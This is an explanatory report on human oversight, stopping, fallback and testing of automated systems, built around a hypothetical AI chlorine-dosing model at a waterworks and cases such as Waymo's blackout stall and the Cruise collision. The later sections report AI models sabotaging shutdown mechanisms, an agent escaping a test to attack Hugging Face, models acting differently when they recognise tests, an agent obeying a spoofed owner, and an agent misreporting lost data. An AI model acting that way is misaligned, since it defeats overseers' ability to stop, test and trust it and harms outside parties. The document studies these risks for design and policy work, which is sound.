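Drivers vary widely in how long they take to resume control of an automated car, even when clearly asked. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a motorway simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 for those who had been reading. In both conditions the slowest took more than 20 seconds. At 30 metres per second, the car would travel about 180 metres before the median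 reader took control and more than 600 before the slowest did. People react faster in an emergency, and Eriksson and Stanton found that earlier experiments reported an average of about 3 seconds. But if designers set the warning time by the average, the slower half of drivers won't have enough time to take over.

Gaube and colleagues note that a safe handover requires the person to know what is going on around her. A driver who has just looked up from a book may take the wheel and brake before she knows what is behind her. At the waterworks, an operator called to the screen has to find out what the model has been doing for the past hour. A short display of recent doses, readings and rejected commands would help more than a louder alarm.

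A system that asks for help also needs something safe to do while it waits. The waterworks can switch to its backup dose of 2 mg/L. The choice is harder for a car in traffic, and harder still if hundreds of cars are waiting for the same few people.

### When many systems ask at once

Suppose ten remote operators each clear a request in 30 seconds, so together they handle 20 a minute. If a storm raises the number of requests to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 40 a minute. After ten minutes, 400 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 20 minutes for an answer. If demand then drops to 10 a minute, the operators need 40 minutes to clear the backlog. To keep up with the surge, the company would need 30 operators or a way to avoid two-thirds of the requests.

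Requests often share a cause, so the usual danger here is that many arrive at once. An operator who supervises six waterworks at night might expect one problem a week. Suppose a faulty update makes all six models overdose the water at the same time. If each takes her 11 minutes to correct, she finishes the third after 33 minutes, just as its tank reaches the limit. The other three tanks exceed the limit, even with the dose cap.

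On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation spiked, the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small. They had worked in smaller outages, but with more cars on the road they contributed to the obstruction in this one.

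The city's account is harsher. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, and the cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The authority writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is probably the number of stoppages, not cars. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, gives 1,593 stoppages from Waymo's data and reports that, according to the company, just over 800 of its cars entered the area. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call.

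Outsiders cannot easily check whether Waymo had enough people. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. These agents answer questions and do not watch the cars continuously. If all 70 had cleared one request every 30 seconds, they could have answered 800 cars in about six minutes. This suggests that some cars asked repeatedly, answers took much longer, or fewer agents were available that evening. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors when it would add capacity. Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned seven companies for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and all seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff help.

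Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the requests by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions with more confidence. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, instead wants the government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Fewer requests would have helped in the blackout, but Waymo can tailor its software only to events it has foreseen. In the same article, Philip Koopman, a computer engineering professor, asks for proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake, which might damage roads and phone networks as well as traffic lights. Neither more confident software nor more staff would then be enough, since the cars might be unable to reach anyone.

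Remote staff can also make mistakes. Markey's office, which is critical of the industry, cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car wrong information. The companies had told the senator that their cars would reject dangerous advice. Communication delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds, which the same document discusses at greater length, matter when someone is driving a car remotely. But in the blackout the cars were waiting for a person to become free, so a faster connection would not have shortened the queue.

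### Where automatic control does better

The evidence above concerns people who catch too few of a machine's errors. In some tasks, however, human decisions cause more harm than the machine's errors do. The treatment of type 1 diabetes is the clearest case with randomised trials.

People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin. Too little leaves their blood sugar high, which damages organs over years, and too much can make them unconscious within hours. Many wear a sensor that measures glucose every few minutes and a pump that delivers insulin. In the older arrangement they read the sensor and adjust the pump themselves, while in a closed-loop system an algorithm adjusts it.

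Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues compared the two in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019). They assigned 112 patients to a closed-loop system and 56 to a pump and sensor without closed-loop control. Over six months, the closed-loop group's average time in the target glucose range rose from 61 to 71 percent, while the other group's stayed at 59. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 more hours in range a day. The closed-loop group also spent slightly less time with low glucose. Wadwa, Reed and colleagues found a similar difference, about 12 points, among 102 children aged two to five in *Trial of Hybrid Closed-Loop Control in Young Children with Type 1 Diabetes* (2023). In that trial, parents made most of the human decisions in the comparison group.

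Both groups in the 2019 trial had continuous sensor readings, so the advantage came from automating the response. A sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, and no patient can act on all of them, especially while asleep. Requiring approval for each adjustment would have brought back the delay that the system removed.

The system in the trials still needed patients to tell it about meals, because the sensor registers food only after glucose has begun to rise, and to deal with failed equipment. One patient in the closed-loop group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after a pump failure. The algorithm was an engineered controller with built-in limits, working on a single well-studied quantity, so the result doesn't apply to a large learned model in a less familiar process. Six months is too short to show whether patients lose the skill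 of managing without the system.

In chlorine dosing, as in insulin delivery, one main quantity changes slowly, the controller can respond more often than a person could, and someone can test the result by hand. It is therefore reasonable to let the controller adjust ordinary doses automatically from sensor readings, within tight limits. The operator is more useful watching for what the model cannot sense, such as a crew about to lift out the probe or an approaching storm.

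### What the EU AI Act requires

European law makes human oversight a duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which INNOQ's *Article 14* and the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduce, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

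- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties cover three of the four conditions fairly well, but none of the five abilities concerns having enough time. A regulator could interpret "effectively" as requiring enough time, but a supplier could also give the waterworks a clear display, a good manual and an override while leaving the operator only 8.6 minutes to do a job that takes 11.

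Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to many systems from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. A system already in service by the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities face a separate rule. The amendment also removed industrial machinery from the full high-risk regime and requires the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation.

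For a waterworks, the critical-infrastructure category covers AI used as a safety component in supplying water. A model that sets the chlorine dose plausibly qualifies, but one that schedules pumps to run when electricity is cheap probably doesn't.

### Green's objection and the replies

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the required oversight. Second, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable, because officials can point to the person overseeing them, who also takes the blame when something goes wrong.

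Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review both before the agency could go ahead. If nobody could show that overseers catch the errors, the agency would have to find another safeguard or drop the algorithm.

Green's examples come from government decisions about people, such as predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend. An official who disagrees with such a prediction has no way to test it that day. The waterworks operator has a chlorine kit, so her oversight can be far better than Green's argument suggests. It still fails if she has too little time, in which case the rule requiring her oversight protects the supplier more than the town.

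Gaube and colleagues agree with critics that overseers often miss errors, sometimes add their own, and in some situations cannot do the job at all. They propose designing oversight as carefully as any other safety system and spreading it over several layers. At the waterworks, the operator would correct a single dose. An engineer would study a month of overrides and find that most came after heavy rain, a pattern no single shift could have noticed. A compliance officer could require the supplier to retrain the model. The slower layers do not depend on anyone reacting within minutes, but they can only prevent later accidents.

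They also judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A company could fail this standard, and naming a responsible person does nothing to meet it. But their framework is a proposal from a research seminar, with worked examples instead of trials, and they largely leave it to future research to work out how to measure effectiveness.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that better-aligned models will not soon make oversight unnecessary, because safety rules require it now and an agent working for people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail however well its makers train it. They caution against relying on better explanations and logs, since a tired reader gains little from more text. They propose breaks, rotations and regular practice without AI, which address the decline in skill that Bainbridge described. These measures take up working hours, which the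 company often wanted to save.

Green and his respondents disagree mainly about who has to prove what before a system goes into use. A waterworks can adopt Green's burden of proof without waiting for a law. It can time its operators in unannounced drills on every shift and compare the slowest result with the available time. If the night operator takes 40 minutes and that is too long, the engineers can lower the dose cap or let the independent cutoff act without her. If they do neither, the model should not control the dose at night.

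## Stopping the pipeline and running without it

When the independent cutoff acts without the night operator, it cuts power to the dosing pump. This stops the overdose, but river water keeps flowing into the tank, now without chlorine, and after a while the tank no longer disinfects it.

### When "off" is unsafe

Suppose the tank needs at least 0.5 mg/L of chlorine to disinfect the water. With the pump off, the dose D is zero and the tank formula becomes C(t) = C0 e^(−t/30). From the normal 2 mg/L, the concentration falls to 0.5 mg/L at t = 30 ln 4, or about 42 minutes. If the cutoff trips at 4 mg/L, the concentration takes about 62 minutes to fall that far. Dirty water shortens both times. If each litre arriving uses up 1 mg of the chlorine already in the tank, a tank that starts at 2 mg/L reaches 0.5 mg/L in about 21 minutes.

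Leaving the pump at its last speed can also fail, because the dose depends on the water flow as well as the pump. If the flow falls to a quarter at night, the same amount of chlorine enters a quarter of the water, and the dose rises from 2 mg/L to 8 mg/L. The concentration in the tank rises slowly because the water stays there four times as long, but it still passes 4 mg/L after about 49 minutes.

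In the safe state, therefore, the pump keeps running under a simpler rule, adding 2 mg of chlorine for every litre the flow meter records. The backup controller described earlier can do this without the probe, but it does not respond to dirt in the river, so somebody has to test the water by hand and adjust the dose.

Sometimes the operator should stop the pump before switching to flow-based dosing. After the bucket accident, for example, the tank holds about 5.1 mg/L. Stopping the pump would bring this down to 4 mg/L in nearly 8 minutes, while flow-based dosing would take nearly 14. The operator should therefore stop the pump first, with a timer that starts flow-based dosing if she forgets to.

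*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technology, describes a disaster that began when firefighters shut down a locomotive. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it on their own, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed, and the air pressure leaked away. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

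### The three stop categories

Machinery engineers distinguish stops by what happens to the power. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories:

| Category | Power to the actuators | A robot arm holding a heavy part | The dosing pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | May coast, or drop the part if no brake catches it | A relay cuts its power |
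| 1 | Stays on until the machine has stopped under control, then goes off | Lowers the part, then loses power | Flushes the dosing line, then loses power |
| 2 | Stays on after a controlled stop | Holds the part still | Stands ready to restart |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, because a machine that still has power could start moving again.

The three categories cover how a machine comes to rest, so none of them describes flow-based dosing. At the waterworks, water keeps arriving after the machine has stopped. A designer therefore has to specify what each actuator does in a stop and what controls the process afterwards.

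### The Cruise collision

A driverless car will often pull over when something goes wrong, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

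The recall notice that Cruise filed with the US road safety regulator gives the same cause as a review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The software wrongly classified the collision as an impact on the side of the car, so it tried to move the car out of the lane. The pull-over routine worked as designed, but it relied on that wrong classification. Anyone on the pavement could have seen that the car must not move. Cruise changed the software so that its cars would stay where they were after such a collision.

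A stopping routine repeats the errors of the perception it relies on, and it tends to run just after that perception has failed. The waterworks would make the same mistake if its stopping routine used the fouled probe to bring the tank back to 2 mg/L. When the cause of an event is unclear, the safer design is to take the action that does least harm under every plausible explanation. That action is not always to stop, because a car that stops dead on a motorway is a hazard, and the Waymo cars that waited at dark traffic lights in San Francisco blocked firefighters.

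### Escalators, process plants and railways

Perez compares four kinds of system by what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies the stop and whose knowledge counts.

An escalator is the simplest case. Anyone can see the danger and press the button, and stopping is generally safe. In February 2026 a man fell and became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before an employee pressed the button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes, though one rescue doesn't prove that the campaign worked. Washington's transit authority had once chosen not to publicise its buttons, for fear of pranks, until a rider was strangled.

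In a process plant, stopping can cause an accident. A reactor holds hot, pressurized, reacting chemicals, and closing the wrong valve first can release them, so trained operators follow a written shutdown sequence. An automatic system takes over if a measurement crosses a set limit. Operators also have to interpret alarms correctly. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, operators blamed high-pressure alarms on a familiar problem with condensed liquid in the pipes. The cause was actually a toxic chemical, which killed four workers.

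On a railway, stopping one train endangers the train behind it. The 1898 rules of London's Metropolitan Railway required the guard of a stalled train to walk at least three-quarters of a mile back along the line and lay small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop and, if no further signal followed, treat the silence as a danger signal. A pipeline can also treat silence as a danger signal. If the pump controller receives nothing from the model for a minute, it can switch to flow-based dosing without waiting for an error message that may never arrive.

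On current trains, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver instead of applying the brakes. The driver then decides whether to continue to a platform where people can get out. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked, but nobody told them, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track. A stop button at the waterworks should therefore show the person who pressed it that flow-based dosing has begun.

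### Where a software agent can be halted

Perez's fourth case, the AI agent, has no single place to stop it. Perez lists six:

| Place | What a halt there does | What can continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Ends new output | Instructions already issued | Model provider |
| Tools and credentials | Cuts the agent's access to a service | The program retries or finds another route | Organisation using the agent |
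| The server running the agent's program | Ends the program | Requests already sent, and a new copy started elsewhere | That organisation or its cloud host |
| The servers running the model | Ends all answers from the model | The program and its pending requests | Model provider |
| The processors | Withholds computing power | Whatever runs on other processors | Chip maker or regulator |
| The electricity supply | Shuts down the local equipment | Effects on other systems, while local logs may be lost | Utility or data centre |

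Stopping the pipeline at any of these places does not recall a message, reverse a payment or restore a changed record. Suppose the waterworks' office agent starts sending contractors faulty maintenance orders, one every 30 seconds, and somebody notices after ten minutes. Stopping the model prevents further orders, but 20 have already gone out and technicians may be closing valves. Somebody has to phone the contractors, and needs a list of the orders the agent sent.

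The order of the steps also matters, but no law that Perez surveyed specifies it. A sensible first step is to revoke the agent's credentials at the services it uses, because that works whatever the agent's program does next. Staff can then hold any pending actions, copy the logs and shut the program down. Revoking credentials also stops any other software that shares them, so an agent should have its own.

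Some models in experiments have sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, so stopping an agent has to depend on controls it cannot alter. Agents can also obey too readily. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop button that anyone may press, like the one on an escalator, carries little of this risk if it only moves the system to its safe state. Commands that delete files or transfer control need proof of who is asking.

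Whoever sees the harm may control none of the six places. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

### How often anything stops a harmful system

Perez also examined the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately coded 1,400 incidents using the same written rules. Perez resolved their disagreements, partly by fixed rules and partly by his own judgement. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

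In 972 of them, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stopped in these ways:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 |

Perez examined incidents in which nothing stopped the system to see whether anything could have. In 340 of them, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent, usually because legal authority was missing (506 incidents) rather than technology (126). Where there was physical harm, however, the missing element was usually technical (51 of 64 cases).

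That last figure is weak evidence about connected machines, although it looks the most relevant to them. Of the 51 cases, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly people who harmed themselves or followed bad medical advice. Only 15 involved vehicles and 9 involved robots. The other 9 were a mixture that included navigation apps.

The database also contains only reported incidents, and a stop that quietly prevents harm rarely becomes news, so the 80 percent figure is weak evidence of how often stops work in general. The coding is also uncertain. The two models' codings of what had stopped the system matched in 80 percent of incidents, but their codings of whether a stop had been feasible matched in only 60 percent. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, mostly harder ones, and changed the coding of 5.

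Some categories are difficult to apply consistently. When a shopping mall withdrew its security robots days after one hit a child, the incident was coded as having no stop because the harm was already over. Uber's suspension of testing after the Tempe crash counted as a stop, although that harm was over too. "Possible" also covered technology not yet built, which helps explain why no incident was coded as impossible to stop. A separate rule assigned deepfakes and similar content to the legal gaps, which contributed to the figure of 506.

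The broad pattern remains without the doubtful cases. Of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, about 83 percent had no stop.

### Who may stop it, and who may restart it

The person who notices a danger often lacks the authority to act on it. After a refinery fire in 2012, California authorized every refinery employee to recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit to order one. But people who have the authority to stop don't always use it. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but they do so only about 3 percent of the time.

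At the waterworks, switching to flow-based dosing by mistake does little harm, so anyone on site could be allowed to do it. Stopping the pump starts the 42-minute countdown, so only the operator should do that. Restarting the model brings back whatever caused the stop, so an engineer should approve the restart.

Before the restart, staff should save records of the model's version, the readings, the doses the model requested, the doses the pump delivered, and what each person did. They should keep these records where the model cannot change them. An agent's own account is not enough, since it can be wrong, as when Replit's agent told a customer that his data was lost when it was not.

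Regulators need the records too. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the collision. The department said Cruise had not shown it the video of the car moving again with the woman underneath. The review Cruise commissioned found that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, in some cases over a poor internet connection, but had not mentioned aloud that the car dragged the woman.

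Aviation has the clearest rules for restarting. When the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it allowed aircraft already in the air to complete their flights but set no date for the fleet's return. It lifted the order 20 months later and listed the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. The Boeing 787 returned from its 2013 grounding once airlines had modified its batteries by an approved method, and the order did not require the accident investigation to finish first. In both cases the aircraft returned on evidence that the danger was gone, and Perez finds nothing comparable in AI law.

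The waterworks could set similar conditions. The crew would first confirm that the probe is in the tank and that its reading agrees with a hand test. For the next day, the model would only recommend doses while the flow-based controller sets them. If the recommendations are sensible, the model would take control again with a lower cap on the dose.

Many controllers add up past errors to decide how much to correct. If such a controller keeps adding errors while it is disconnected, its first command when it is reconnected may be extreme. Engineers call this windup, and they prevent it by restarting the controller from the dose the pump is already delivering.

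### Whether staff can run the plant by hand

The SANS survey asked security chiefs whether their plants would keep running if an attacker took over the company's office computers. Zorz reports that all who answered said yes, and 62 percent of them expected to rely temporarily on manual controls. The 696 practitioners in the main survey, who would have to run those controls, were less confident:

| Could critical processes run safely by hand for more than 48 hours? | Share |
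|---|---|
| Yes | 15 percent |
| Partly | 34 percent |
| Did not know | 40 percent |

The question was about working without any central control system, which is much harder than losing one AI model. A plant that could not do this might still manage without its AI. The 40 percent is more worrying, because a plant that had practised would know the answer. The security chiefs' answers suggest why many plants have not practised. Only 58 percent said their exercises had to include plant managers and frontline staff, compared with 83 percent for office IT security.

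The knowledge is also concentrated in a few people. In the survey, 68 percent of respondents said losing one or two veteran employees would delay the response to an incident or create severe risk. AI could make this worse by eroding manual skills, as CISA warns.

A fallback may have to last much longer than 48 hours. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days later. Few businesses can have depended on it, because it had been public for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it. But the same could happen to a model that thousands of businesses use.

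The waterworks can estimate the staff time needed to run without the pipeline for 19 days. If flow-based dosing needs a hand test every two hours and each test takes 15 minutes, staff spend 3 hours a day on testing, or 57 hours in all. A small team can do that if enough of its members, including some on the night shift, know how to run the test.

### What the law requires

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies written for AI and found binding stop requirements in seven. Only three of the seven apply to a system while it is running:

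- The EU AI Act requires the stop function described in the previous section. It also obliges an organisation using a high-risk system to suspend it if there is reason to think that it presents a risk even when used as instructed. No public authority can order anyone to use the stop function.
- South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.
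- Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. State agencies can also order a suspension or recall.

None of the 40 gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

This count understates the law's power over machinery because Perez left out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes. California, for example, stopped Cruise by suspending its driverless permits. Older laws also have gaps. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant; the government has to ask a court to do it. The court must still let the people needed for a "safe and orderly" shutdown stay.

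No AI-specific US law gives anyone the power to halt a running system. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced on 23 July 2026, would create that power. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and Lieu, its lead sponsor, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January.

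The US AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earn their operator at least $500 million a year. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that companies would have to remain able to restrict access, reduce computing power, disable single capabilities or shut a system down completely. The Department of Homeland Security could order such steps after certain incidents, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down or killing at least ten people through unintended conduct. The company would carry out the order, preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had complied. Defying an emergency order could cost the company $20 million a day.

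The bill would not apply to the waterworks' dosing model, which is far too small, but it could apply to the large language model behind the office agent. The government could then cause the agent to stop even if the waterworks had done nothing wrong, and the company would have to warn users only where possible. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test and became public two days before the bill was introduced.

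### The harm of needless stops

An unnecessary stop can cause harm. An escalator's emergency stop can throw riders off their feet, so operators use a slower stop for ordinary halts. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. CISA warns that false alarms from AI can cause unnecessary downtime and even safety incidents.

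A simple calculation shows how strong the evidence for a stop needs to be. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, H the harm if a real fault continues, and S the harm of a needless stop. Ignoring the alarm costs pH on average. Stopping costs (1 − p)S, assuming that the stop prevents the harm completely. Stopping is the better choice when

p > S / (S + H)

If an overdose is 100 times as harmful as a needless switch to flow-based dosing, the switch is worthwhile when the alarm has more than about a 1 percent chance of being real. If the only available stop is to shut off the town's water, and an overdose is twice as harmful as a needless shutoff, the shutoff is worthwhile when the alarm has more than about a 33 percent chance of being real.

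The check described earlier raised 526 false alarms for one real fault, so each alarm has a 0.2 percent chance of being real, which is too low to justify even the gentle stop. Requiring two alarms in a row would raise the chance to roughly two in three if false alarms were independent. If storms caused 20 false pairs a year, about one pair in 21 would be real, which is enough to justify switching to flow-based dosing but not shutting off the water.

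Frequent needless stops also lead people to weaken the protection, as Uber did with its test car's emergency braking before the Tempe crash. A more accurate alarm helps, but making the stop less harmful often helps more, because staff then have little reason to delay it or switch it off.

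## Testing the connected system and monitoring it in use

The waterworks' probe, model and pump controller can each pass their makers' tests and still overdose the town when connected. Suppose the supplier trained the model on a simulator in which every dose reached the tank at once and every reading was current. In that simulator, the quickest way to hold 2 mg/L is to dose at the pump's maximum of 10 mg/L whenever the reading is below 2 and to stop whenever it is above.

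At the plant, a new dose takes five minutes to travel down the pipe, the probe takes two minutes to respond, and the software that smooths the readings adds another two. The tank therefore keeps receiving 10 mg/L for nine minutes after it passes its target. The concentration reaches 10 − 8e^(−9/30), or about 4.1 mg/L, by the tank formula, which is over the limit even though every part meets its specification. With the normal dose cap of 5 mg/L, the peak would be about 2.8 mg/L, and the concentration would keep swinging around the target.

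Human errors can also go unseen until the parts of a system are connected, as with the Waymo car mentioned earlier that passed a school bus. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes the incident, based on the NTSB's preliminary findings. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, the car stopped for the bus, whose red lights were flashing, and sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus had active signals. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car then passed the bus. A test that ended when the car stopped would have recorded a success and missed the agent's error.

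### The order of tests

CISA and its partners advise starting on equipment built for testing, where crude tests allow quick changes. More realistic systems with real hardware come next, and the live plant last. The waterworks could divide this into six steps:

| Step | What it can show | What it cannot show | Result that blocks the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | What the model would have done with real past readings | What would have happened next | An unusual dose that nobody can explain |
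| Simulation | How the loop behaves over time, even in dangerous conditions | Anything the simulator leaves out | The tank leaves the range of 0.5 to 4 mg/L |
| Real hardware, simulated tank | Delays, lost messages, restarts | Real water and ordinary working days | A protection acts too late to prevent harm |
| Silent running beside the existing system | How the model handles live readings | The effects of its own doses | Laboratory tests repeatedly favour the existing system |
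| Advisory use | Whether operators understand and question the model | How the loop behaves with nobody approving doses | Operators accept planted errors |
| Limited closed-loop use | The whole loop, under supervision | Rare events | The independent cutoff trips, except in a drill |

The engineer should write down the blocking results before the tests begin, because it is easy to find excuses for a bad result afterwards.

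Replay takes few resources, but recorded readings don't change in response to the model's output. Suppose the operator dosed 2 mg/L on the recorded day and the model, given the same readings, outputs a dose of 3 mg/L. An hour later the recording still shows 2 mg/L, while a real tank would hold about 2.9 mg/L. From then on, the model is working from readings that its own doses would have changed. Silent running uses live readings but has the same weakness, because the model's doses never reach the tank.

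In a simulation, the AI's commands affect the readings it receives next, but a fault such as the probe ending up in a bucket occurs only if someone has programmed it. The third step connects the real pump controller, network and alarms to a computer that simulates the tank. This would reveal the delay caused by the smoothing software even if the supplier's simulator had omitted it.

Silent running requires removing the model's write access, since a setting labelled "test" may not stop it from acting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

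An LLM agent may also recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study of models that often reason about what an evaluator wants. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in use. The scores were therefore useful for comparing models, but less reliable for predicting how often a model would misbehave in use.

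In the last step, the waterworks might let the model control the dose only by day, between 1.5 and 3 mg/L, with an operator present. It can then relax these limits one at a time. If a step fails, testing restarts at the earliest step the repair could affect. For a new version of the model, that is usually the first step.

### Causing faults on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to see whether the protections respond. With the real hardware and the simulated tank, the engineer can freeze the probe's signal, scale it to 80 percent, cut the link to the model, deliver a setpoint ten minutes late, or restart the pump controller in the middle of a dose. For each fault, she records the worst concentration in the tank and how long the system takes to reach its safe state.

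Suppose the engineer drops the signal to zero while the 5 mg/L cap is in force. If the alarm sounds within a minute and the backup controller takes control one minute after that, the pump delivers the wrong dose for two minutes and the concentration in the tank peaks at about 2.2 mg/L. If the alarm clears itself as soon as the reading is steady again, the concentration keeps rising towards 5 mg/L, and the engineer finds the mistake without harming anyone.

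Two faults can also happen at once. Eight kinds of fault make 28 pairs, and testing each pair at three water flows and three levels of dirt takes 252 runs. A simulator can finish these overnight, but real hardware runs at the speed of the process, so the same tests take ten and a half days at an hour per run. CISA notes that software copies of controllers can speed up testing where physical effects don't matter. The waterworks could run every pair in simulation and repeat the worst ones on hardware.

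The *SLAMSpoof* laser experiments described earlier injected faults on real vehicles and showed how large the error in a calculated position can be. An engineer would also need to know whether the car then leaves its lane, brakes or hands over control. Testing this requires injecting the same error into the complete car on a closed track.

The waterworks should inject faults into the live plant only if their worst outcome is harmless. It could cut the model's link on a weekday morning with an operator standing by, which would also test whether she can run the dosing without the model.

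### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a system fails in a share p of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 clean trials, the engineer can say with 95 percent confidence that the system fails less than 1 percent of the time. A system that fails exactly 1 percent of the time would still pass all 300 about one time in twenty. If she sees one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so she needs roughly 474 trials to make the same claim.

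Trials count separately only if their outcomes could have differed from one another. Three months of silent running give the waterworks about 130,000 one-minute readings, but perhaps only four storms. If the model handles all four without failing, the upper bound on its failure rate is 53 percent, so it might still fail in half of all storms. Simulated storms can add trials, but only for the kinds of storm the simulator reproduces well.

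### What robotaxi mileage shows

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this bound to self-driving cars. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

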